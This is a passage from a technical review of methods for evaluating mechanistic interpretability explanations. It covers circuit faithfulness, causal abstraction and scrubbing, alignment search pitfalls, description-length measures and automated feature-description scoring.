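Researchers also use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, 2026) tested whether the scores are good enough for this. They took published circuits for four tasks, including IOI, and made up to 180 altered versions of each by replacing some of its parts with the same number from elsewhere in the network. They did the same with the circuits of ten small networks from InterpBench, a benchmark whose circuits are known in advance.

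The researchers gave each version a faithfulness score, based on KL divergence, on 100 prompts. They then measured its behaviour on another 100 prompts as the share of its answers that matched the network's or, on one task that involves comparing years, the share that were valid. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score behaved worse. The counts for pairs of altered versions on the four tasks with published circuits are as follows.

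| Ablation used for the faithfulness score | Pairs misranked | Misranked with a loss of 5 points or more | Median loss when misranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 5.7% | 0.7% | 1.0 points |
| Mean | 15.5% | 5.9% | 3.0 points |
| Zero | 32.1% | 21.0% | 14.1 points |

The problem was more common among circuits that automatic methods found for the same four tasks. Even with resample ablation, the score misranked 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, though the average loss was at most 2 points.

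Geng and colleagues always measured behaviour under resample ablation, so the lower two rows of the table compare one kind of ablation with another. Miller and colleagues had already shown that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the kind of ablation, so we should expect some disagreement, and it doesn't show which ranking is wrong. If Geng and colleagues had measured behaviour under zero ablation, the scores based on resampling might have looked unreliable instead.

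The resampling row is fairer, but most of its reversals are small. On a task with one answer per prompt, each measurement of behaviour uses 300 runs (100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals), so a loss of one point is a difference of three answers. Since the two scores also come from different prompts, chance alone would reverse some close pairs. KL divergence and answer agreement can also rank a pair differently without either being wrong, as in the example with 51 and 49 per cent. The 0.7 per cent of pairs with a loss of at least 5 points are the strongest evidence of a real but uncommon fault.

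The measure of behaviour also gives little weight to the network's errors. At an error rate like the one Zhang and colleagues found, the network would make about one mistake on 100 IOI prompts, so a circuit can count as the better one while reproducing almost none of the network's mistakes.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replaced signals, which change the conditions under which the rest of the circuit works. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least half a point and the faithfulness score favoured the wrong circuit on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the network's real signals on some of the connections outside them, trying up to 50 selections for each pair. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the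 available groups of connections, typically a single group, was enough.

This shows that a ranking can depend on a handful of signals from outside the circuits. It is weaker evidence that those signals had made the original ranking wrong, because a search with 50 attempts may reverse many close rankings, including correct ones. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show whether it does. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the restored signals may also supply information that a circuit could not have computed itself.

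Running a circuit alone requires replacing the other signals somehow, so no measurement is neutral. A sensible policy is to treat small differences in faithfulness as ties and to trust larger ones only if they hold under a different ablation. Changing the metric is a weaker check. In 5,809 of the 151,605 comparisons behind the table, the worse circuit scored better on KL divergence and two other metrics.

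### From one template to another

A high score on one kind of prompt may not carry over to another, even within the same task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the difficulty or the type of name. For each variant, they found a circuit containing 5 per cent of the network's connections and tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower on the new variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling error could explain.

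Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants across three models, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In GPT-2 small, replacing names like "Mary" with labels like "Person X" was enough to make transfer fail in both directions. On the labels, the circuit for ordinary names scored 0.56, compared with 0.83 for the labels' own circuit. On ordinary names, the labels' circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit.

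Rai and colleagues take this as evidence that a network may use different mechanisms for different versions of a task. That may be true of the seven pairs that failed in both directions, but the one-way failures are weaker evidence because the search doesn't reliably find the best circuit for a variant. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on BABA prompts scored 0.85 on passive sentences, while the circuit found on passive sentences scored only 0.52 on them. One circuit may therefore do worse than another because of a poor search rather than a different mechanism.

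The overlap between circuits has a similar problem. Circuits from pairs that transferred in only one direction typically shared 55 per cent of their combined connections, only slightly less than the 58 per cent shared by circuits found on two halves of the same data.

A circuit can also score well on a mixed set of prompts while combining two mechanisms that the score doesn't distinguish. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in GPT-2 small on an equal mixture of IOI prompts and repeated sequences of names. It scored 0.63 on both tasks, about as well as a circuit found for either one alone. But the circuit found only on the sequences scored −0.47 on IOI, worse than ablating everything. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so it was largely those two circuits joined together. Evaluators should therefore report results for each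 kind of prompt separately.

### What a sound test states

Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting correct and error agreement separately, along with the number of prompts behind each, the circuit's size and the ablation rule. The report should also list the templates and any components that keep running without an explanation. The main entries for Wang and colleagues' circuit would be as follows.

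| Item | Result for the IOI circuit |
|---|---|
| Network and choice of answers | GPT-2 small, choosing between the two names in the prompt |
| Test inputs | 15 templates in both name orders, on prompts held out from discovery |
| Prompts scored | 10,000 that the network gets right and 884 that it gets wrong |
| Parts that keep running | 26 heads, each at one position, and all the MLPs |
| Replacement signals | Averages or resampled values from ABC prompts |
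| Normalised faithfulness | 0.96 with averages, 0.64 with resampled values |
| Correct agreement | 99.5% with averages, 91.2% with resampled values |
| Error agreement | 15.2% with averages, 40.6% with resampled values |

Resampling nearly triples error agreement, but it also makes the circuit lose about 8 per cent of the network's right answers, so some of the extra matches may arise because the circuit makes more mistakes of every kind.

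## Check the internal steps as well as the outputs

Two programs can return the same output for every input and still work differently inside. Selection sort finds the smallest number in a list, swaps it into first place and repeats this on the rest. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among the ones before it. Starting from 4, 3, 2, 1, one step of selection sort gives 1, 3, 2, 4 and one step of insertion sort gives 3, 4, 2, 1, though both end with 1, 2, 3, 4.

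If a decompiler turned a selection sort into an insertion sort, its output would still serve an analyst who only needed to know that the function sorts a list. But a mechanistic explanation is a claim about the steps, so it is false if it names the wrong algorithm.

A task usually has many possible solutions, so right answers don't reveal which method a network uses. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe this as a common reason for studying the inside of a network in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They also warn against dismissing behaviour as evidence, because an algorithm may fail in a distinctive way in unusual cases. Wang and colleagues relied on such a failure when they repeated both names to confuse GPT-2 small. But this kind of evidence can't distinguish between candidate algorithms that give the same output for every input.

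### Two ways to add three numbers

Suppose a small network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and stores an intermediate value $h$ in one of its units. One explanation is that the network computes $h = a + b$ and then adds $c$. Another is that it computes $h = b + c$ and then adds $a$. Both give the right total for every input, so comparing outputs cannot show which is correct.

An intervention can show whether $h$ is $a + b$ or $b + c$. We run the network on a "base" input of 1, 2, 3 and on a "source" input of 10, 20, 40. Then we run the base input again, but overwrite $h$ with the value it had on the source input. The output will be (10 + 20) + 3 = 33 if $h = a + b$, and 1 + (20 + 40) = 61 if $h = b + c$.

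An evaluator needs to test many pairs of inputs, because some pairs don't distinguish the two explanations. With 10, 20, 12 as the source, for example, both predict 33. Reading $h$ on the base input would also distinguish them, since it should be 3 under one explanation and 5 under the other. But a network may store a value it never uses, so the evaluator has to overwrite $h$ to show that later steps depend on it.

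Researchers call this an interchange intervention. It is also called activation patching or resampling ablation (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). The circuit tests used resampling to remove a signal, but here the new value matters because the explanation has to predict its effect on the network.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction extends this test to a whole algorithm. The evaluator writes the algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. The evaluator then defines an alignment, which maps each variable to a part of the network and that part's activations to the variable's value. The algorithm passes if interventions on the network always have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm.

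Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. $B_1$ is 1 if the first two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, match, $B_2$ is 1 if the last two match, and the answer $C$ is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ match. They align the circuit with a small network that has two hidden layers of four units. The first two units hold $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, which are equal only if $x_1 = x_2$. So the alignment translates this pair of units as $B_1 = 1$ if they are equal and $B_1 = 0$ otherwise. It translates an output of zero as $C = 1$ and a positive output as $C = 0$.

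The base input is 0, 0, 1, 0. Its first pair matches and its second doesn't, so $C = 0$. The source input is 1, 0, 0, 0, where only the second pair matches, so $C = 0$ as well. If we replace $B_1$ in the base run with its value from the source run, neither pair counts as matching, so the algorithm predicts $C = 1$. In the network, the same intervention replaces the two zeros in the base run with the values 1 and 0 from the source run, and the output translates as 1, as predicted. Both runs originally gave 0, so the network can't have produced 1 by carrying over the source's answer.

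In general, write $L$ for the network and $H$ for the algorithm. The condition is

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

where $i$ is an intervention on the network, $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains, this equation alone doesn't say where the network represents each variable. A constructive abstraction adds that requirement by giving every variable its own separate group of units.

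Real networks often spread one value over many neurons, so researchers have to search for the alignment, usually with distributed alignment search (DAS). *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that DAS leaves the network and the algorithm fixed and trains only the alignment, looking for directions in activation space where swaps have the effect the algorithm predicts. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer.

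Interventions can miss a cause when two parts of a network can each produce the same effect, because changing one of them may change nothing. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this overdetermination. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are an example. A swap with no effect is therefore weaker evidence than a swap with the predicted effect.

### Causal scrubbing

Researchers at Redwood Research introduced a related test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. It replaces activations in ways that should make no difference if the explanation is right, whereas an interchange intervention usually changes a value and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

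For the network that adds 1, 2 and 3, one possible explanation is that $h$ holds $a + b$ and nothing else. We can test this by running the network on another input with the same value of $a + b$, such as 3, 0, 7, and copying $h$ from that run into the original one. If the explanation is right, $h$ is still 3 and the total is still 6. If $h$ is really $b + c$, the copied value is 7 and the total becomes 8.

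The full method does this for every part of the network included in the explanation, working backwards from the output. If a part is irrelevant according to the explanation, the evaluator replaces its activations with those from a randomly chosen input. The evaluator then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

A very detailed explanation can pass too easily. If $h$ depends on every detail of the input under the explanation, the only permitted replacement is $h$ from the same input, which changes nothing. The score therefore needs to come with a measure of how much the explanation simplifies. Average performance can also hide errors that cancel out, as it can with circuits.

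### Checking every step

Researchers normally use causal abstraction and causal scrubbing to judge an explanation by the outputs that follow an intervention. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) object that this never directly compares the explanation's intermediate states with the network's. They base their alternative on abstract interpretation, which analyses programs by tracking descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. For example, an analyser that tracks only signs can determine that a positive number times a negative number is negative.

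Palumbo and colleagues divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. An abstraction function $\alpha$ translates activations into the explanation's symbols, and a concretization function $\gamma$ translates symbols back into typical activations. The explanation must satisfy four axioms.

| Axiom | What the evaluator runs | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence | One step of the explanation, starting from the network's translated state | The network's translated state after that step |
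| Prefix equivalence | The explanation from the input up to that step | The network's translated state after that step |
| Component replaceability | The network with one step replaced by the explanation's version | The network's normal output |
| Prefix replaceability | The network with every step so far replaced | The network's normal output |

An exact match on every input would be too much to ask, so each axiom allows an error rate $\epsilon$. Prefix equivalence at step $i$, for instance, requires

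$$\Pr_{x}\big[\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

where $t_{\le i}$ and $h_{\le i}$ are the first $i$ steps of the network and the explanation. The prefix axioms are there because errors can build up. If each of ten steps goes wrong on a different 5 per cent of inputs, every step looks good separately, but the whole explanation could fail on half of all inputs.

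### A network that solves logic puzzles

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer they had trained to solve 2-SAT problems. Each of their problems was a list of ten conditions on up to five variables, such as "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or not $x_2$", and the network had to determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables met them all. It was right on 99.76 per cent of test problems.

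In their explanation, the network tries the possible assignments by brute force. The first layer gathers the two halves of each condition in one place. There are 32 possible assignments, and 34 neurons in the second layer's MLP respond to problems that particular assignments solve. If any of these neurons responds strongly, the network classifies the problem as solvable.

They described the neurons in two ways. In the simpler version, each neuron has a list of assignments and switches on if any of them solves the problem. But some assignments make a neuron less active, so the second version uses fitted decision trees, which can express such exceptions. The error rates below are upper limits of 95 per cent confidence intervals.

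| Test of the neuron step | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the predicted neuron states are wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Problems on which replacing the steps so far changes the network's answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

An evaluator who looked only at the network's answers would choose the lists, though they describe the neurons much less accurately. The answer depends on whether at least one neuron is on, so an explanation can be wrong about which neurons are on and still give the right answer.

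The internal errors are less severe than they look, because one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as a failure. If errors in different neurons were independent, which they probably aren't, failure rates of 30.9 and 18.2 per cent would require only about 1.1 and 0.6 per cent of individual neuron states to be wrong.

The figures also depend on the translation. For the first layer, the explanation recovered the conditions perfectly on the test problems if "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or $x_0$" counted as the same, but the error limit was 84.9 per cent if order mattered. Ignoring order is reasonable here because it barely affects the second layer. The evaluation also set every neuron that was "on" in the explanation to an artificially high activation before running the rest of the network, which is harder to justify. Without this boost, the replacement changed up to 24.9 per cent of answers with the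 decision trees and 13.5 per cent with the lists.

A second case study shows how much the choice of translation can matter. It concerns a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 113. According to an earlier analysis, the network represents the numbers as sines and cosines, combines them with trigonometric identities and picks the answer with the highest total. Palumbo and colleagues found that this explanation matched the network perfectly on their test inputs when they treated intermediate states as equal if they had the same later effects. When they instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place, the error rate was 100 per cent. Grouping states by later effects makes the internal check partly another check on outputs, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that it limits how well the equivalence axioms can check the inside of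 the network.

### Several circuits in a four-neuron network

Even when researchers can list every possible circuit, the evidence may not single one out. The forum post *poking and editing the circuits* is part of a series on finding the right circuit in a tiny network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of two neurons each.

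XOR has only four inputs, and several choices of neurons gave the right answer on all four. Many of these circuits weren't contained in one another, so the researchers couldn't take the smallest as the core of the rest. Each choice also allowed several sets of connections, which they set aside for later.

They widened the range of inputs, first with random noise and then with values far outside the normal range, such as 0 and 10 in place of 0 and 1. Two circuits, labelled #34 and #44, did best, but the tests didn't convincingly separate them. Under noise, #34 agreed more often with the network's yes-or-no answer, while #44 seemed to follow the network's numerical output more closely near the input 0, 0.

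Training the network with almost no noise made the circuits easier to tell apart but did not make it easier to choose one, because circuit #44 did better with noise and a third circuit, #47, did better on inputs outside the normal range. Such training fixes the network's behaviour at four points and leaves it largely unconstrained elsewhere, so a circuit's agreement with the network far from those points is weak evidence of how the network computes XOR.

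Unlike the two ways of adding three numbers, which give the same output on every input, the XOR circuits give different outputs on some inputs. But which circuit does better depends on the range of inputs tested, and the task doesn't determine which range to use. Extending the range doesn't settle the choice, because there is always a larger one.

Interventions helped somewhat. When the researchers changed neurons that the network and the circuit shared, #34 predicted the effects slightly better than #44. Setting these neurons to extreme values made the test useless, probably because the neurons had reached the limit of their range and all the circuits responded alike. Every candidate failed when the researchers made extreme changes to neurons outside the circuits.

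A sequel, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, swaps the whole circuit, or everything outside it, between runs on different inputs. Several circuits scored perfectly both on being sufficient to restore the original answer and on being necessary to keep it. Circuit #34 clearly beat the others only on the scores that measured the influence of the rest of the network. Even on those scores, versions of #34 with the same neurons but different connections all tied.

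### When more than one explanation passes

One small XOR network can't show how common such ties are, but they occur in other networks too. Other researchers listed the possible logic-gate explanations of very small networks and found ties at every stage. Several circuits could pass, and the same circuit could have several passing interpretations. Several algorithms could pass the intervention tests, and a single algorithm could fit in several places in the network.

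Some non-uniqueness in explanations is harmless. "The network sorts the list" and "the network sorts the list by insertion" can both be true, because the second just adds detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that researchers have to accept non-uniqueness if they want to compare interpretations meaningfully. Williams and colleagues go further and reject the search for a single correct way to divide up a network. They would judge a division by how well it helps researchers understand causes, make predictions and intervene.

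That answer works for descriptions at different levels of detail, but $h = a + b$ and $h = b + c$ can't both be correct, because they predict different results for the same swap. When two explanations have passed every test so far, an evaluator should look for an intervention on which they disagree. If none of the available tests can distinguish them, the evaluator should report both.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

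The alignment poses a more serious problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently flexible alignment can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that each layer's activations still identify the exact input and that, for any required output, some setting of those activations could produce it.

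Flexibility causes trouble under those conditions because the alignment can run the algorithm itself, in place of the network. It can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and choose new activations that make the network produce that output.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues went beyond the theorem by experimenting on networks that couldn't solve the IOI task. They used a simple algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible, non-linear alignment, the algorithm reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia language models whose weights were still random. It also aligned with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task.

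In practice, some algorithms could not be aligned well. On a task of comparing pairs of vectors, an algorithm that began by copying the first vector scored around 50 per cent with every kind of alignment, perhaps because even the most flexible alignment was too small. Even so, a high score from an unrestricted alignment is almost worthless without a control. A natural control is to run the same search on a network with random weights, where a high score can't come from anything the network has learned.

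### Restricting the alignment

The standard reply is to allow only linear alignments, which are too simple to implement most algorithms themselves. This assumes that networks store the relevant information along straight directions, but there is good evidence that they store some information non-linearly. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear alignments improved roughly as the model learned the IOI task and became nearly perfect only at the end of training. An eight-layer non-linear alignment was nearly perfect throughout training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find the linear result intuitively more convincing but admit that they can't justify this formally. Even linear alignments sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

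Testing on new material is a simpler safeguard. The non-linear alignment did badly when the training and test prompts used different names. A correct account of how the network handles names shouldn't depend on which names were in the training set.

The evaluator also has to say which interventions count as equivalent. In a second circuit from Geiger and colleagues, one part computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Another part checks whether the first two inputs match, but its result doesn't affect the answer. A one-to-one translation turns the second circuit's states into those of the original circuit. But changing $B_1$ alone in the original corresponds to changing two variables at once in the second. Whether the two circuits count as the same computation depends on whether the evaluator treats those changes as equivalent.

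Linear alignments can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical neuron added to a language model. The neuron records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but isn't connected to anything later in the model. An alignment can still make it appear to control whether the next verb is singular or plural.

For example, suppose the unused neuron holds −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and a second value, which controls the verb, is −1 for singular and positive for plural. "The man" gives −3 and −1, with a sum of −4 and a difference of −2. "The woman" gives 3 and −1, with a sum of 2. If the alignment replaces the sum for "the man" with the sum for "the woman" and keeps the difference, the new numbers must add up to 2 and differ by −2, so they are 0 and 2. The second value has risen from −1 to 2, and the verb becomes plural, because the intervention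 has connected two values that the network itself never connects.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a more worrying example in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy. A person adding 27 and 64 carries a one, since 7 + 4 is 11. If the model does the same, copying "no carry" from the sum 18 + 11 into this one should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations, the usual kind of alignment in DAS, couldn't produce this effect reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear alignment could, using two dimensions of the activations.

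That looks like evidence for a carry step, but removing those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. Other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss, so the two dimensions may still play a part. But the same kind of alignment could also make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no ordinary method of addition would do. Together, these results make the alignment a poor guide to how the model adds.

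An evaluator can run both checks on any claimed variable by removing it to see whether the behaviour suffers, then testing whether the same method also finds variables that make no sense. Restricting alignments to rotations reduces the risk of finding spurious variables, and gave the more cautious result here, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can still find them under stricter conditions.

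### Networks with a known algorithm

All these tests would be easier to judge against a known correct answer. The transformers that Tracr compiles from RASP programs come closest to providing one, because researchers know which component computes each variable. An explanation that describes a component as counting tokens is wrong if that component was compiled to compare positions, even if the explanation scores well.

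Compiled networks have much tidier weights than ordinary ones. InterpBench tries to reduce this difference by training its networks. Researchers choose an algorithm and train a network to respond to interchange interventions as the algorithm would. The training also penalizes any effect that parts outside the chosen circuit have on the output. The resulting weights are more like those of an ordinary network, but the circuit is still known.

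Such networks are good for exposing bad methods, because a method that can't recover a short program from a network built to contain it is unlikely to do better on a large language model. These networks can also expose bad tests, as Miller and colleagues showed with their Tracr transformer.

Success on the test networks carries over less well to ordinary ones. Each test network's algorithm was chosen because it was short and easy to state, but ordinary training may not produce such an algorithm. A trained network may spread one variable over many components, use a component for several purposes or have backups that hide the effect of an intervention. InterpBench also gives an advantage to methods based on interchange interventions, because its networks were trained to respond well to them. Its weights are more realistic, but success on them still doesn't show that a method would work on a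 network that wasn't trained to have a clean circuit.

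## Score readability without human readers

Testing explanations on people is slow, so researchers usually rely on scores a computer can produce. Some measure a property of the explanation itself, such as its length, and others measure how well a language model can use it. None of these scores shows that the explanation is true. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive while misrepresenting how a model reached its decision.

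### Counting parts

The simplest measure is size, such as the number of connections in a circuit, features in an attribution graph or lines in a program. Researchers use a similar count, $L_0$, for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of features from a large dictionary. $L_0$ is the number of features active at once, and a lower $L_0$ (greater sparsity) is supposed to make the activations easier to read.

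Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, object that such counts treat simple and complicated parts alike, and that it isn't always clear what qualifies as one part. For example, one line of Huang and colleagues' nine-line copying program contains a matrix with more than 16 million entries. The usual count of 26 heads for the IOI circuit leaves out all the MLPs.

A related test, minimality, checks whether a circuit needs every part it contains. The evaluator removes each part and sees whether the circuit's performance changes. A backup head may seem useless until the main head is removed, so the evaluator can remove other parts before testing it. A circuit can pass this test and still be too complicated to understand.

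### Counting bits

Description length counts bits instead of parts. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine using an SAE to send someone a network's activations. For each active feature, the sender has to identify the feature and give its value. Picking out one feature from a dictionary of $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits, so if each value takes $B$ bits, the length for one token is at most about

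$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

By this formula, a circuit with fewer parts can need a longer description. Suppose one circuit has 20 features from a dictionary of 1,024, and another has 15 features from a dictionary of 1,048,576. With 7 bits for each value, their lengths are

$$20 \times (7 + 10) = 340 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 15 \times (7 + 20) = 405$$

The second circuit has five fewer parts, but each takes 10 more bits to identify. Features in larger dictionaries also tend to be narrower, so they take more words to explain. For example, an SAE may have dozens of features for the letter P, each for a different context, and the explanation of each one has to specify the context as well as the letter.

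In a real SAE for GPT-2 small, 65 of 25,000 features are active on a typical token, and describing them takes 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 raw numbers would take 5,376. If every possible text of 128 tokens had its own feature, only one feature would ever be active, but it would take about 1,999 bits to identify and 7 more to give its value, for a total of 2,006. (The paper's figure is 13,993, apparently because it multiplies by 7 where its own formula adds 7.) This sparsest description is therefore longer than the real SAE's, and it is useless as an explanation because each feature means only "this exact text". The comparison slightly favours the real SAE, which captures 93 per cent of the variation in the activations, while the other two schemes are exact.

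Sparsity scores can also improve when features are split needlessly. Suppose an SAE has one feature for French text and one for questions, each independently active on a tenth of tokens. An average of 0.2 features are active per token. If we replace them with three features, for French statements, questions in other languages and French questions, the average falls to 0.19, because a French question now activates one feature instead of two. But the description length, calculated from how often each feature is active, rises from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token. Splitting would shorten the description only if French and questions occurred together much more often.

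Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the measure on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs that reproduced the images equally well. The features looked like whole digits in the sparsest SAEs and like small fragments in the least sparse. In the SAE with the shortest description, they looked like pen strokes, which different digits share. The result is encouraging, but the researchers judged the features by eye and used one simple dataset.

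The formula leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary, because the sender transmits it only once, however many activations follow. But a reader has to learn what the features mean, which may be most of the effort of understanding a single behaviour. Adding up the bits also assumes that each feature can be understood separately. If a feature's meaning changes when it is combined with another, the total understates how much the reader has to learn.

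### Explanations as compression

In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to care about length. On their account, we understand a set of observations when we have a shorter description from which we can reproduce them or predict new ones. An equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's movements. In the same way, Huang and colleagues' three-line program for finding the most frequent character replaces one with 16,201,616 lines.

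But compression isn't enough for understanding. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. They add that the best explanation depends on which concepts the reader already has and what they want to do. "It's an induction head" is a complete explanation for some researchers but meaningless to most other people. Description length therefore applies only to a particular reader, and a formula that counts bits doesn't specify who that reader is.

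The two authors see promise in a method called compact proofs. An evaluator uses the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy, then measures how much computation the proof takes. Running the network on every possible input would give the exact accuracy, but would take an enormous amount of computation. A good explanation makes the proof much faster to compute while keeping the bound close to the true accuracy, so the method rewards explanations that are both accurate and simple. However, nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models, and a proof that takes little computation may still be hard for a person to follow.

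### Predicting activations from a description

Researchers usually describe a feature in a sentence, and they want to know whether the sentence is right as well as short. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard test in 2023. One language model, the explainer, reads passages that activate a neuron and writes a description, such as "names of rivers". Another, the simulator, reads only the description and some passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the actual activations $a_t$ and the predictions $\hat{a}_t$ over all tokens:

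$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A perfect match gives a correlation of 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations give about 0. Multiplying every prediction by ten doesn't change the correlation, so predictions can score highly even when they are far too large. Paulo and Belrose had to correct this fault before they could run their descriptions inside Pythia.

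*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares this simulation score with three others. In detection, a model reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Purity measures whether the feature's strongest activations occur on text that matches the description. These scores measure how accurately a model can use a description to identify where a feature is active, but not whether the feature affects the network's answer or whether the description helps a person.

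Van der Ben and colleagues scored about 250 features from each of two language models, changing one choice in the procedure at a time. For each choice, they calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. A share near 1 means features keep their scores when the choice changes, and a share near 0 means the scores are mostly noise. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M.

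| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random sample of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Rewording a description made little difference to simulation and detection scores, but drawing a different random sample of passages changed them greatly. Researchers often use these scores to compare types of SAE, but on Pythia the type of SAE accounted for less than 7 per cent of the variation in simulation scores, while the random sample of passages accounted for 59 per cent.

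Some of the instability may be genuine, since a feature that responds to computer code should score differently on code and on Wikipedia. But scores also changed between two collections of general web text, which is harder to explain that way. The figures would also be low if the features were all about equally easy to describe, because there would then be few lasting differences between them.

Average scores are more stable than the scores of individual features. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But for every score except fuzzing, the ten best features in one random sample overlapped with the ten best in another only about as much as expected by chance. Choosing a few features for their high values on these scores in a single sample is therefore largely random.

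### High scores without a description

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that simple rules could beat language models at fuzzing tests without using the description. The tests were stored on Neuronpedia, a public website about features. In tests of GPT-2 features, the passages that activated a feature had 1.9 marked tokens on average, and the others had 3.6. A rule that only counted marks was right 96.9 per cent of the time, compared with 83.8 per cent for the language models (guessing would give 50 per cent).

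This rule required knowing in advance how many marks the false examples contained. Another rule, which used only the unlabelled marks in each test, still scored 90.2 per cent on 500 more features, while the language models scored 84.4 per cent. A small set of tests for another model, Gemma-2-2B, was inconclusive.

Simulation tests can also reveal the answer through the way their passages are cut or ordered. Neuronpedia cuts many of its passages to 17 tokens around the point where the feature is most active. In 91.3 per cent of the passages Chen examined, the peak was on the middle token, so predicting 1 there and 0 everywhere else gave a correlation of 0.732. OpenAI's 2023 data files list the five passages with the strongest activations first. On 400 neurons, a rule based on this order alone scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

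These results don't show that the language models exploited such clues. When Chen removed the clues from the marks, the score of the Llama model that had judged many of the stored tests stayed about the same. Descriptions also helped on passages cut at random points, where one model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it read the right descriptions, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions between features. The score of 0.331 is better evidence for a description than the 0.732 on the centred passages, because a rule can do as well on those passages without a description.

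### Labelling whole attribution graphs

An attribution graph can contain hundreds of features, so researchers usually sort them into groups by hand and name each group, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites an estimate that this takes one to two hours for a full graph. Two recent systems automate the work.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built one of them, *ADAG*, which works on neurons. It measures how much each input token contributes to a neuron's activation, and how far the neuron raises or lowers the logits of likely outputs. It then groups neurons with similar profiles. A language model writes candidate labels for each group, a simulator predicts the group's profile from each label, and the system keeps the label whose predicted profile correlates most strongly with the actual one.

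Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. A language model describes each feature based on a few passages that activate it and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. The same model then sorts the descriptions into groups and tidies the result.

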